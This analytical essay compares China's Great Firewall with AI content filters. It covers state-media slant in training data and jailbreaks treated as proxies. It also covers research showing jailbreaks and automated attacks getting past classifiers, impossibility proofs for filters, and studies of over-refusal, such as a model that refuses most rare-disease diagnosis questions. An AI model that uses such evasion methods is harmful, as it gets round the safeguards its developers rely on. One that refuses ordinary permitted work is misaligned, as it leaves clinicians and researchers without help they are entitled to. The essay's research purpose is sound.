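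Text from China can carry the effects of censorship abroad in a loosely similar way, though the Firewall's DNS injectors play no direct part. Writers avoid forbidden subjects, platforms delete posts, and the state publishes its own version of events. Web crawlers collect the text that remains, and developers in other countries train models on it.

### Censored text in training data

In *The Impact of Online Censorship on LLMs* (2024), Ahmed and Knockel searched Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that many developers use for training. They looked for 326 sites known to follow Chinese censorship rules and found pages from 325 of them. This showed that censored text was available to developers, but not how much there was or whether it affected any model. The paper mainly proposed an experiment.

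The following year, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt reported the results in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. Mainland China mostly uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones, so the researchers could ask the same question in both scripts without changing the wording. They asked seven Western models about 1,147 sensitive subjects, including censored keywords and the names of political prisoners, and used 491 ordinary nouns as a control. They repeated each prompt ten times.

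Some answers differed sharply between simplified and traditional characters. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in northwest China, the answer in simplified characters mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, while the answer in traditional characters described concentration camps and genocide.

The researchers compared refusals, how opinionated the answers were, and how closely the subjects were associated with positive and negative adjectives. They also trained a classifier to recognise censored writing, using text from Chinese Wikipedia and from Baidu Baike, a mainland encyclopedia that must follow the censorship rules. The classifier correctly sorted 91% of a separate set of news articles.

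They ran each test on Chinese prompts and on English prompts that requested an answer in one of the scripts. With seven models, each test produced 14 results. The table counts the statistically significant ones.

| Test | Sensitive subjects (of 14) | Ordinary nouns (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 12 | 3 |
| Opinionated wording | 10 | 4 |
| Similarity to censored text | 7 | 6 |
| Association with adjectives | 3 | 5 |
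| Total (of 56) | 32 | 18 |

The larger number of differences on sensitive subjects, which Ahmed and colleagues take as support for their hypothesis, is weaker evidence than it appears. The classifier test gave almost as many significant results for ordinary nouns, where censorship should hardly matter, even though the smaller number of nouns made such results harder to obtain. The refusal test counted differences in either direction, and with Chinese prompts the models refused more often in traditional characters (9,835 times) than in simplified (7,850).

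The researchers acknowledge they can't establish the cause because developers don't publish their training data. Cultural differences or the amount of text available in each script could also produce such results.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, came closer to isolating the cause. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset based on Common Crawl, for long passages that matched about 730,000 articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular Chinese leaders or political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

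They then took copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen little Chinese, and trained them further on state-scripted news, on other state-controlled news about similar subjects, or on random Chinese web text. After a copy had trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects.

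One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the copy trained on 64,000 random web documents answered yes. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

The training also affected answers in other languages, especially traditional Chinese. If the same happens in commercial models, comparing answers in simplified and traditional Chinese, as Ahmed and colleagues did, will miss part of the influence.

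Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so they compared answers to Chinese and English prompts. Nine raters judged pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which prompt language each came from. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they did so about 50% of the time, as expected by chance. Other commercial models showed the same tendency when a language model did the judging, including on questions that real users had asked.

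The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there, models' answers in that language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. Messing, a co-author, repeated parts of the work with current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model he tested was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

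These comparisons can't prove that state media caused the slant in any particular commercial model. Waight and colleagues argue that this is the best explanation for all their results together, and the Llama experiment shows that state media can cause such a slant.

A model's answers can depend on the language used as well as on who built the model. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) classed 1 of 1,200 English answers from DeepSeek-R1 as propaganda, and 2 of 1,200 from OpenAI's o3-mini-high. Both models produced more propaganda in Chinese, and DeepSeek's produced about 1.5 times as much as OpenAI's. But Messing found the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro overwhelmingly favourable to China in both languages.

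Languages with little text online may be especially exposed. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media accounts for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

### Checking and removing a false answer

A site's owner decides which addresses belong to it, so there is an authoritative record to check a DNS answer against. A large site may have many valid addresses, but a server at a forged address cannot present the site's certificate.

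Some slanted answers are also easy to check, such as a false date or a denial that an event took place. Others depend on emphasis, or on how someone defines a word like "democracy", and there is no authoritative record to check them against. The raters in the 2026 study judged which of two answers was more favourable to a government, not which was closer to the truth. English-language text also has its own slants.

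Unlike a model's weights, a false DNS record expires, although another forgery may replace it. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular training data without making the model worse.

A model also usually has no single stored item to delete, because training mostly changes how probable different answers are. Commercial models had memorised some state-media text, though. Given the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases, they could complete between 3% and almost 10% of them.

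Filtering the data before training a new model would avoid this problem, but a blocklist of websites would not be enough. Only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep the other 88%, much as blocking a site does not block copies of its pages elsewhere.

Fable 5's hidden safeguard lacked this permanence, since Anthropic applied it while the model was running and replaced it within days. The safeguard was like a forged DNS answer because it was targeted and concealed. The slant from training data is like a forged answer that has been stored, because it reaches people whom the original censor does not govern.

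### Is safety filtering censorship?

In *AI Alignment Is Censorship*, Wang and Göksel define censorship as any intentional suppression of content from an information system by states or companies. By this definition, a filter for weapons questions and a filter for questions about Tiananmen Square are both censorship. Wang and Göksel point out that developers use the same techniques for both, removing material from training data, training the model to refuse, and adding instructions or filters around it.

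They object that the word "alignment" makes control over content sound like a purely technical improvement and draws attention away from the companies and governments that exercise it. They do not claim that all censorship is wrong, but they want companies to disclose what they suppress and let users appeal. They also expect companies to block too much, because a company may be liable for text it generates in ways that a platform is not liable for other people's posts.

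The definition requires intent, so if an American company unknowingly trained a model on slanted Chinese text, the censor would be the state that shaped the text, not the company.

The main arguments against calling safety filters censorship are their purpose, their openness and the user's freedom to go elsewhere. Anthropic says Fable 5's main filters are meant to prevent serious harm, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while China's rules also protect the government from criticism. But purposes are often mixed. China's rules also cover obscenity and ethnic hatred, and Anthropic gave several reasons for limiting help with AI development. It worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards and helping America's adversaries, but it also cited its ban on using Claude to build competing models.

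Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group Fast.ai, questioned the safety argument. In a post that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, he argued that a company that wants to slow AI's self-improvement should stop using its own best model for that work and let everyone else use it.

A restriction is easier to challenge when it is disclosed, but disclosure doesn't determine whether it is censorship. A government block that comes with a notice, like South Korea's, is still censorship. Willison welcomed the visible version of Anthropic's safeguard but still wanted the company to drop that category of refusals altogether.

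A stronger distinction is that someone Claude refuses can try another company's model or run an open-weight one. People in mainland China have less choice, because the Firewall and the state's content rules for chatbots apply whichever service they pick. Wang and Göksel reply that only a few companies can afford to train the best models, so a government could pressure all of them.

A user who sees a refusal can look for another source, but one who receives a slanted answer may not realize they need to. Another model trained on the same web pages may have the same slant.

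## Is a jailbreak like a proxy?

A user who sees a refusal can also try to get past it, usually with a proxy on a filtered network and with a jailbreak on a chatbot. Both disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one, and both depend on a difference between what the filter examines and what finally arrives. A device at China's border examines a packet addressed to an unlisted server, and that server then fetches a banned site. Similarly, an input filter examines a prompt that looks harmless, and the model then answers the harmful request inside it.

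The gap exists in both cases partly because a filter that has to check everything can't do much work on each item. For example, moderate traffic was enough to weaken the Firewall's QUIC filter. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI filters are usually far smaller than the models they protect, because a very large filter would be expensive and would delay answers.

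The people who run the filters have also reacted similarly, by treating disguise as a reason to block. The Firewall blocks some traffic for having no recognisable features, and Cunningham and colleagues mention that Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block certain kinds of encoded text. This probably does less collateral damage on a chatbot, because few people have an innocent reason to disguise a question to one, while encryption is normal on the internet.

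### Who controls the far end

A proxy server's operator wants the user's connection to work, and the server shares a protocol and encryption keys with the user's software. A censor between them can look for the server and block it, but can't read the traffic or change how the server behaves.

Someone who attempts a jailbreak has no such partner. The company that runs the filter usually runs the model too, and the model has been trained to refuse, so the jailbreak has to work on both. The company can also read the whole exchange and the model's internal activations. If it discovers a successful jailbreak, it can use the record to improve the filter or retrain the model. A censor would have comparable power only if it ran the proxy server.

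Relay services are literal proxies, but they don't disguise the prompt, so a customer who wants a forbidden answer from the original model still needs a jailbreak.

### Listed names and judged meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, give a definition of filtering that fits both systems. If P is the set of permitted texts, a filter f handles a text x as follows:

f(x) = x, if x is in P

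f(x) = x′, otherwise

Here x′ is a permitted replacement, such as a refusal. Syntactic and semantic rules differ in how the controller defines P. A syntactic rule depends on whether certain patterns are present, such as slurs from a fixed list. A semantic rule depends on what the text means, for example whether it explains how to commit a crime.

The Firewall's DNS blocklist is a syntactic rule, which a device can check almost instantly. A proxy works even when the device applies the rule correctly, because the proxy's address is not on the list. Once the censors add that address, the proxy stops working for everyone.

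An output filter for weapons knowledge has to apply a semantic rule to text that did not exist until the model wrote it. Nobody can list every harmful answer in advance, so the filter has to estimate what each one means, and a jailbreak succeeds when that estimate is wrong. (Some chatbot filters are closer to a blocklist, such as the input filters of several Chinese chatbots.)

One advantage of judging meaning is that a classifier can catch an attack nobody has recorded, whereas an address block can't stop a proxy nobody has found. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, concludes that filters based on classifiers or statistical features cope better with new attacks than filters based on fixed rules. Training a classifier on one jailbreak may therefore stop others like it, but the company can't easily tell how many, and the new training may change how the classifier treats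 harmless text.

### What disguise costs

A proxy may slow a page down but normally delivers it intact, whereas a jailbreak can make the answer worse because the model has to process the wording that disguises the question as well as the question itself.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks that had got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under the first attack and to 49% under the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

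Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reported drops in accuracy of up to 91% on a set of maths problems. But some methods barely reduced accuracy, and the methods that succeeded most often did not consistently cause the smallest or largest drops. Larger versions of Llama 3.1 did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

Results have been different for newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of questions about biology and other sciences. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked safeguards in real use. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and counted the best result, since a determined attacker would also try several.

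The table gives each loss as a share of the model's normal score. For example, Opus 4's larger loss is (74.2 − 32.3) / 74.2, or 56%.

| Model | Attack | Share of normal score lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | More damaging of two attacks | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Less damaging of two attacks | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Average of 28 attacks | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | Average of 28 attacks | 7.7% |
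| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | Strongest automated attack | 2% |

The Opus 4 figures come from GPQA Diamond alone. In the 2026 tests, that set required the most reasoning, and the average loss on it across all models was 21.8%, compared with 12.0% on a set that mostly tested recall. The table therefore overstates the improvement from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6. Comparing Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.6 is fairer, because both faced the same attacks and questions. Zhu and colleagues found that the weaker models often failed to understand heavily disguised questions.

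The strongest automated attack also got past Anthropic's classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on the model. Attackers had to run an automated search to find it, but making it better at evading the classifier did not make the model's answers worse. Zhu and colleagues advise developers who argue that a model is safe to release not to rely on jailbreaks damaging its abilities.

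Multiple-choice questions may understate how much jailbreaks degrade a model's performance on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, some of the jailbreaks reduced performance on an agentic task by an average of 40%. On shorter questions, though, a jailbreak now leaves the model's answer nearly as intact as a proxy leaves a web page.

### Limits on filtering by meaning

The experiments don't show whether a better filter could stop every jailbreak. Two groups of researchers have tried to prove mathematically that some kinds of filter can't.

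Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, proved in 1953. Under this theorem, no general procedure can determine from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Since chatbots write programs, no filter can reliably recognise every harmful one. The theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real ones. They cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

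Their main result concerns output filters and also holds for texts of limited length. It has three assumptions:

- The model can transform its answer in any way the user specifies.
- The user may be able to reverse the transformation, and the filter does not know how.
- A harmful text still counts as harmful after a transformation that its reader can reverse.

Under these assumptions, any permitted text could be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that reads only the answer must allow everything or nothing. A provider could avoid the problem by allowing only answers from a list approved in advance, but the chatbot would then do little more than pick from that list.

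Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user could assemble something harmful from answers that are each harmless. Even a perfect filter would miss this if it judged each answer separately. But the user would have to know how the parts fit together, so people who already have some expertise pose the greatest danger.

They conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem, not just as a matter of training better classifiers. When a security problem has no complete solution, engineers often limit what each user can reach and watch for suspicious behaviour. For example, a company could keep untrusted users and documents away from a model that has access to sensitive data or tools. AI companies take the same approach when they check users' identities and monitor accounts.

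Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not cover filters that read the model's internal activations, and that the strict all-or-nothing conclusion does not cover filters that read the prompt and answer together. Anthropic's exchange classifier, introduced later, reads both. If the prompt explains how to disguise the answer, the classifier has that explanation too, though it still has to interpret it correctly.

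### Filters that do less work than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied a different weakness, the difference in computing power between a filter and a model. Their main theorem concerns input filters. In simplified form:

For any varied source of harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

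The filter's developers may query the model while training the filter, but the filter can't read the model's weights while filtering. The filter must also accept most harmless prompts, because otherwise it could stop every attack by rejecting everything.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a predetermined amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Nobody has proved that such puzzles exist, but cryptographers have proposed several kinds based on different mathematical problems.

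"Much faster" has a technical meaning. If solving the puzzle takes t steps, the proof usually applies to filters limited to about t^ε steps, where ε is between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion and ε is 0.5, the filter can take only about a million steps, so the model does a million times as much work. The proof may not cover a filter that does a tenth or even a hundredth of the model's work.

The 2025 paper also considers models that cooperate with an attacker. If the two share a secret key, no efficient filter can recognise the harmful prompts, even one that uses more computation than the model. This closely resembles a proxy, where the user and the server share a key that the censor lacks. The main theorem needs no shared key, but it applies only to much weaker filters. A provider can try to ensure that its own model has no secret arrangement with attackers, but a censor has no such control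 over a foreign proxy.

Ball and colleagues prove that there are models whose harmful answers no efficient output filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter also reads the prompt and does more computation than the model. But the theorem uses a specially chosen measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult. This measure can represent consequences that become clear only when someone acts on the answer. Their example is a business plan that would cut costs by subtly steering a company away from certain groups of clients.

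Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is easy to build if harmful answers are easy to recognise. The theorem therefore matters less for a detailed weapons recipe, which a trained reader could identify, than for advice whose effects are hard to foresee. Another result covers filters that rewrite a prompt instead of rejecting it. It relies on hidden patterns in generated text, called watermarks, that survive the kinds of editing the filter may do.

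### Do the proofs apply to real chatbots?

The main theorem proves that some models can't be protected by a much weaker input filter, but it doesn't show that any particular chatbot is one of them. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) applies the results more broadly, to every filter-based system and all future technology.

Ball and colleagues built the model in the proof for this purpose, and they concede in the 2025 paper that it "may exhibit contrived behavior". But they argue that an outside filter is supposed to work whatever model it protects, so one counterexample rules out a general guarantee. They also mention a weakness in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed artificial until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. These are good reasons not to promise perfect safety, but they don't show how often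 real filters will fail.

The 2026 version of the paper adds an experiment with two small, publicly available filters and 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34% of the prompts through, and ShieldGemma let through 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts further, Llama Guard 2 let through between 66% and 88%, depending on the method.

The experiment is stronger evidence that these filters were weak than that the theorem explains their weakness. Llama Guard 2 has 8 billion weights, while two of the three models it protected had 3 billion and 7 billion, so its failures with those two can't be explained by the filter being smaller than the model.

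*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) objects that the output theorem's proof depends on a hidden channel between the model and the judge of harm. The model puts a secret message in its answer, which the judge can read but the filter can't. A model that did this would fail the paper's basic requirement that a system behave as intended when nobody is attacking it.

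They propose measuring security by how much an attacker can raise the failure rate. If p is the probability that the system behaves as intended without an attacker, then:

attacker's advantage = failure rate under attack − (1 − p)

For example, a system that fails 1% of the time normally and 4% of the time under attack gives the attacker an advantage of 3 percentage points. Under this measure, an imperfect system can still be hard to exploit, whereas an impossibility theorem rules out only perfect systems.

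Villa and colleagues also prove that if a model reliably gives helpful answers and a separate filter reliably recognises harmful ones, even under attack, the combination is both helpful and harmless by their definitions. The proof does not show how to build such a filter, and they accept that the filter may need to be about as complex as the model. Ball and colleagues similarly conclude that filtering takes about as much computation as the model itself, and that it also requires access to the model's internals.

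Greg Gluch, who helped prove the theorem, told Quanta Magazine that the team began by asking whether anyone could align language models "externally without understanding how they work inside". Activation probes instead use the model's internal state. If that state encodes the real meaning of a disguised prompt, a probe may be able to detect it with little compute.

That means the theorem doesn't cover probes, but it doesn't prove that they work. Glukhov and colleagues had already warned that guarantees for filters of this kind could be hard to establish. A company that adds its own filter to another company's model usually can't read the activations. Neither can a regulator without access to the model, which is why Ball and colleagues want auditors to be able to examine a model's weights.

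### Does more filtering reach zero?

A different argument concerns training. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, published in July, point out that safety training often makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. If P is the probability of answer y to prompt x before safety training, and P′ is the probability afterwards, they assume that:

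P(y | x) > 0 implies P′(y | x) > 0

They then argue that a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times will let some harmful answers through. But the probability of this could be extremely small, so the size of the risk has to be measured.

To measure it, they gave several models prompts about cyberattacks and other harmful subjects. Their simplest filter collected up to 64 answers to each prompt and returned the one that looked least risky. The table shows how often the returned answer counted as harmful.

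| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues describe the remaining rates as a "harm floor", because they fell more slowly after 16 answers and never reached zero. But the largest model's rate was still falling, from 12% to 9%, so the figures don't show where it would have stopped.

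The floor may also come from the way the filter recognised harm. Suppose that each answer from Llama 3.2 had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, and that the filter could always recognise a harmless one. It would fail only if all 16 answers were harmful:

0.42¹⁶ ≈ 0.0000009, or about one in a million

The measured rate was 28%. Either the filter often chose badly, or some prompts produced harmful answers nearly every time. Collecting more answers would do little to fix either problem.

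The researchers also used keywords and simple patterns to decide which answers were harmful. If these rules wrongly flagged some harmless answers, the measured rate could stay above zero even with no harmful answers left. One of the other filters was called "white-box", which normally means having access to a model's internals, but it used clues such as answer length, not activations. The study therefore provides little evidence about defences like Anthropic's.

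The simplest filter also had to return one of the model's answers, even if all of them looked risky. A commercial filter can block them all, so a company willing to refuse more harmless requests can reduce harmful answers further.

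## How much harmless use gets blocked?

Stricter filtering blocks more harmless requests. The Firewall overblocks mainly because sites share IP addresses and because some of its domain-name rules match too broadly. AI filters overblock because harmful requests are rare and often look like ordinary ones.

### Shared addresses and lookalike names

When the Firewall blocks a network address, every site at that address becomes unreachable. *Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists* (2024) lists 718 domains that China may block, based on failed connections. Most of the domains with such failures were not on the Firewall's lists of blocked names, which suggests that it was blocking the servers that hosted them. This does not show how many were blocked only because they shared an address with a target, since any of them may have been the target itself.

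Overblocking caused by loose name rules is easier to measure. The Firewall's DNS filter had a rule for torproject.org, the site of a group that makes software for anonymous browsing. The rule matched any name ending in those letters, so it also blocked mentorproject.org and ventilatorproject.org. Of the 311,000 blocked names that GFWatch found in 2020, about 41,000 (13%) were unrelated names that matched a loose rule. Hoang and colleagues traced 15,000 of them to three rules, for 919.com, jetos.com and 33a.com.

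In 2022 and 2023, the GFWeb study by Hoang and colleagues found that the censors had corrected nine of the ten worst DNS rules by requiring a dot before the name, so that each rule covers only the site and its subdomains. A few loose rules remained in the filter for unencrypted web traffic, but the 41,000 figure is out of date.

That figure also leaves out rules that work as written but cover too much. GFWatch found that the Firewall blocked every name under cs.colorado.edu, the domain of the University of Colorado's computer science department, so students in China could not reach the department's course site during the pandemic, when many had to study remotely.

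### The failure of January 2014

On the afternoon of January 21, 2014, DNS lookups in China began returning the same wrong address, 65.49.2.178, for unrelated names ending in .com, .org and .net. Nothing at that address responded. About two-thirds of the country's websites stopped working, including the search engine Baidu and the news portal Sina, although names ending in .cn were unaffected. The false answers stopped within half an hour, according to the monitoring group GreatFire. Most sites were back before 5 p.m., but some DNS servers could cache the wrong address for up to 12 hours.

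Chinese officials blamed hackers and pointed out that the address belonged to Dynamic Internet Technology, an American company with ties to the Falun Gong spiritual movement that makes software for getting round the Firewall. The company denied any involvement.

Independent researchers thought it more likely that someone had misconfigured the Firewall's own DNS injection. GreatFire's main evidence was that people who queried Google's DNS service also received the wrong address. This suggested that a device was forging replies in transit, because a fault in China's DNS servers would not have affected queries to Google's. Several Chinese experts added that hackers would have had to disrupt all of the country's high-level DNS servers at once.

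This evidence strongly suggests that the false answers came from the Firewall. It does not prove that they were an accident, since an intruder who controlled the Firewall could have produced the same result.

### Rare harm and false alarms

An AI filter can make very few mistakes per exchange and still be wrong about most of what it stops. Suppose that a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. The 100 is invented for this example, because nobody outside the companies knows the real number. The flag rates are the two that Cunningham and colleagues compare for Anthropic's weapons filters on real traffic, 0.38% for the 2025 version and 0.05% for the final 2026 system. Even if each filter catches all 100 harmful exchanges, the results are:

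| | 0.38% flag rate | 0.05% flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges stopped | 38,000 | 5,000 |
| Harmful exchanges among them | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless exchanges among them | 37,900 | 4,900 |
| Share of stopped exchanges that are harmful | 0.26% | 2% |

The last row is the number of harmful exchanges caught divided by the number stopped, so for the newer system:

100 / 5,000 = 2%

With 1,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100, the share would be 20%. If the filter missed some of them, it would be lower.

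If 2% of the exchanges a filter blocks are harmful, it stops 49 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. If no other effects matter, blocking is worthwhile when a harmful answer does more than 49 times as much damage as a mistaken refusal. That is easy to believe for detailed help with a chemical weapon but much harder to believe for a rude joke, which is one reason to use a separate, aggressive filter only for the most dangerous subjects.

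The Firewall's 13% can't be compared directly with the AI example's 98% because the two percentages measure different things. GFWatch counted domain names as wrongly blocked only if they matched a rule by accident, so everything on the censors' own list counted as correctly blocked. It also counted names rather than visits. The AI example starts from all traffic and measures how often the filter finds something rare.

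### Who gets refused

Claude Fable 5's original biology filter was much broader than Anthropic's weapons filters and blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic says it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while it improved the filter.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found in July that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam and 20% of questions about published biomedical research. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of either set. Difficulty did not explain the refusals. Fable 5 failed to answer 258 of the exam questions correctly, mostly because it refused them, and all three other models answered 215 of those correctly.

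The worst results came from a set of 1,122 rare-disease cases, each listing a patient's symptoms and asking for ten likely diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 99.4% of them. When the researchers reworded the refused cases more neutrally, it still refused 90.7%. In this second run, the rate ranged from 49% to 99.7% across the source collections and was highest for one made up largely of severe inherited metabolic disorders in children. (The paper attributes these collection rates to the original wording, but the case numbers match the second run.)

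Okonkwo and colleagues expected a weaker model to answer the blocked questions but found no sign that one had. They used the API, where blocked questions went unanswered unless the developer had opted in to automatic switching to a weaker model.

The July results describe the filter before Anthropic retrained it in August. The new version is meant to allow everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, but it still blocks professional biology and drug development. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company also keeps a safety margin by deliberately blocking requests that are very likely harmless.

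Other models differ enormously in how much harmless biology they refuse. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The versions differed mainly in the target, which could be an ordinary human protein, one from a more dangerous organism, or a toxin or protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. The researchers call these benign, borderline and dual-use. They then calculated how well each of 19 models told the extremes apart:

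J = refusal rate for dual-use prompts − refusal rate for benign prompts

J is 1 if a model refused every dual-use prompt and no benign ones, and 0 if it refused both at the same rate.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
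| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts as Opus 4.6, but it could not refuse more dual-use prompts because Opus 4.6 already refused them all. Grok also refused all 15 prompts in a separate, plainly harmful set, so its low refusal rate on benign prompts did not come from answering prompts regardless of harm.

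However, J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success, even though those prompts described legitimate research. The prompts were also plain requests, not jailbreaks. A filter that has to withstand disguised requests may need a wider margin than one that only has to score well on this test.

Some overblocking comes from judging a request by its vocabulary. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports that models may refuse a routine task that contains alarming keywords but miss a hazard concealed in a protein structure file. The Firewall similarly blocked lookalike domain names because it matched a string of letters and not the site behind it. However, *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models and found that most answered the large majority of harmless biology questions. Its data also suggest that models can refuse more high-risk questions without refusing more biology questions in general.

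In April 2026, PiunikaWeb reported that Claude was also blocking professional security researchers. Once something in a conversation had triggered the filter, even a simple follow-up message could be rejected, and the researcher had to start again. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's security partners ran into refusals too.

Overblocking can make a model harder to evaluate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model.

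### Appeals and special access

AI companies mainly try to avoid blocking professionals' harmless work by verifying who the professionals are and then relaxing the filter for them. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, according to Anthropic. Red Team Access covers authorised attempts to break into systems, and the third level is called Specialized Access. Applicants must give Anthropic identifying details, a description of their work and a statement about their security controls. Independent researchers can get only Defense Access.

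In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, one user, Helton, received approval a few days after applying. Approved users are still blocked from some work, including ransomware development. A letter from Anthropic's safeguards team, hosted by Fintable (2026), includes instructions for approved users to report a suspected false alarm so that staff can review the block.

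Biologists had to wait longer. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme for life scientists, while other biology and chemistry researchers were still limited to its Opus models. By the time of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life scientists could apply through their own verification programme. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. In describing the programme, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers.

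These programmes do little to help a student revising for an exam or a parent trying to understand a child's rare disease. Such people have no professional status to verify, so they depend on the company improving the filter for everyone.

### Who pays for mistakes

When the Firewall blocks harmless sites, much of the harm can fall on people other than its operators. People in China lose access to the sites, and the sites' owners lose visitors. Hoang and colleagues suggest that owners avoid registering domain names that contain a blocked one, which leaves the owners to work around the censor's mistake.

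Some of the harm occurs outside China. About 5,100 of the lookalike names had all their authoritative DNS servers in China, so lookups from abroad had to cross the Firewall and could receive forged answers. Forged answers also send unwanted traffic to the companies whose addresses they contain, such as Facebook. The researchers expect this traffic to burden those companies' servers, but they didn't have access to the records needed to measure it.

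The state bears some of the harm from the firewall's mistakes, since the 2014 failure took major Chinese businesses offline. It also corrected most of its worst domain-name rules. But a user in China cannot switch to another national firewall.

An AI company can lose customers by refusing their requests, so it has a direct reason to fix mistaken refusals. According to Silicon Canals, a spokesperson acknowledged the day after Fable 5's launch that the safeguards were too strict, and the improved biology filter followed in August. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5's prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to find false alarms, but this storage policy led some evaluators to withhold confidential test questions.

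Even with competition, the company bears only part of the harm from its filter's mistakes. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal can halt an automated research project at whichever step it occurs. If that delays a treatment, patients lose far more than the company does. Victims would also suffer most of the damage from a harmful answer. The company's own losses and gains are therefore a poor guide to how strict the filter should be.

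### When valuable traffic protects what is hidden in it

Researchers who study ways around censorship have long argued that the risk of overblocking can protect forbidden traffic. If a censor can't distinguish that traffic from traffic the economy needs, it has to block both or neither, so a censor unwilling to lose the valuable traffic has to let the forbidden traffic through.

The Firewall's treatment of large hosting companies fits this argument. GFWeb and GFWatch found that the Firewall blocked about 77,000 base names at Cloudflare and 66,000 on one of Amazon's networks. Filtering so many sites by name makes sense if the censors don't want to cut off everything those companies host. But they spare the other traffic only while they consider it worth keeping. In 2020 they blocked every connection that used an early method of encrypting site names, presumably because few important services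 depended on it yet.

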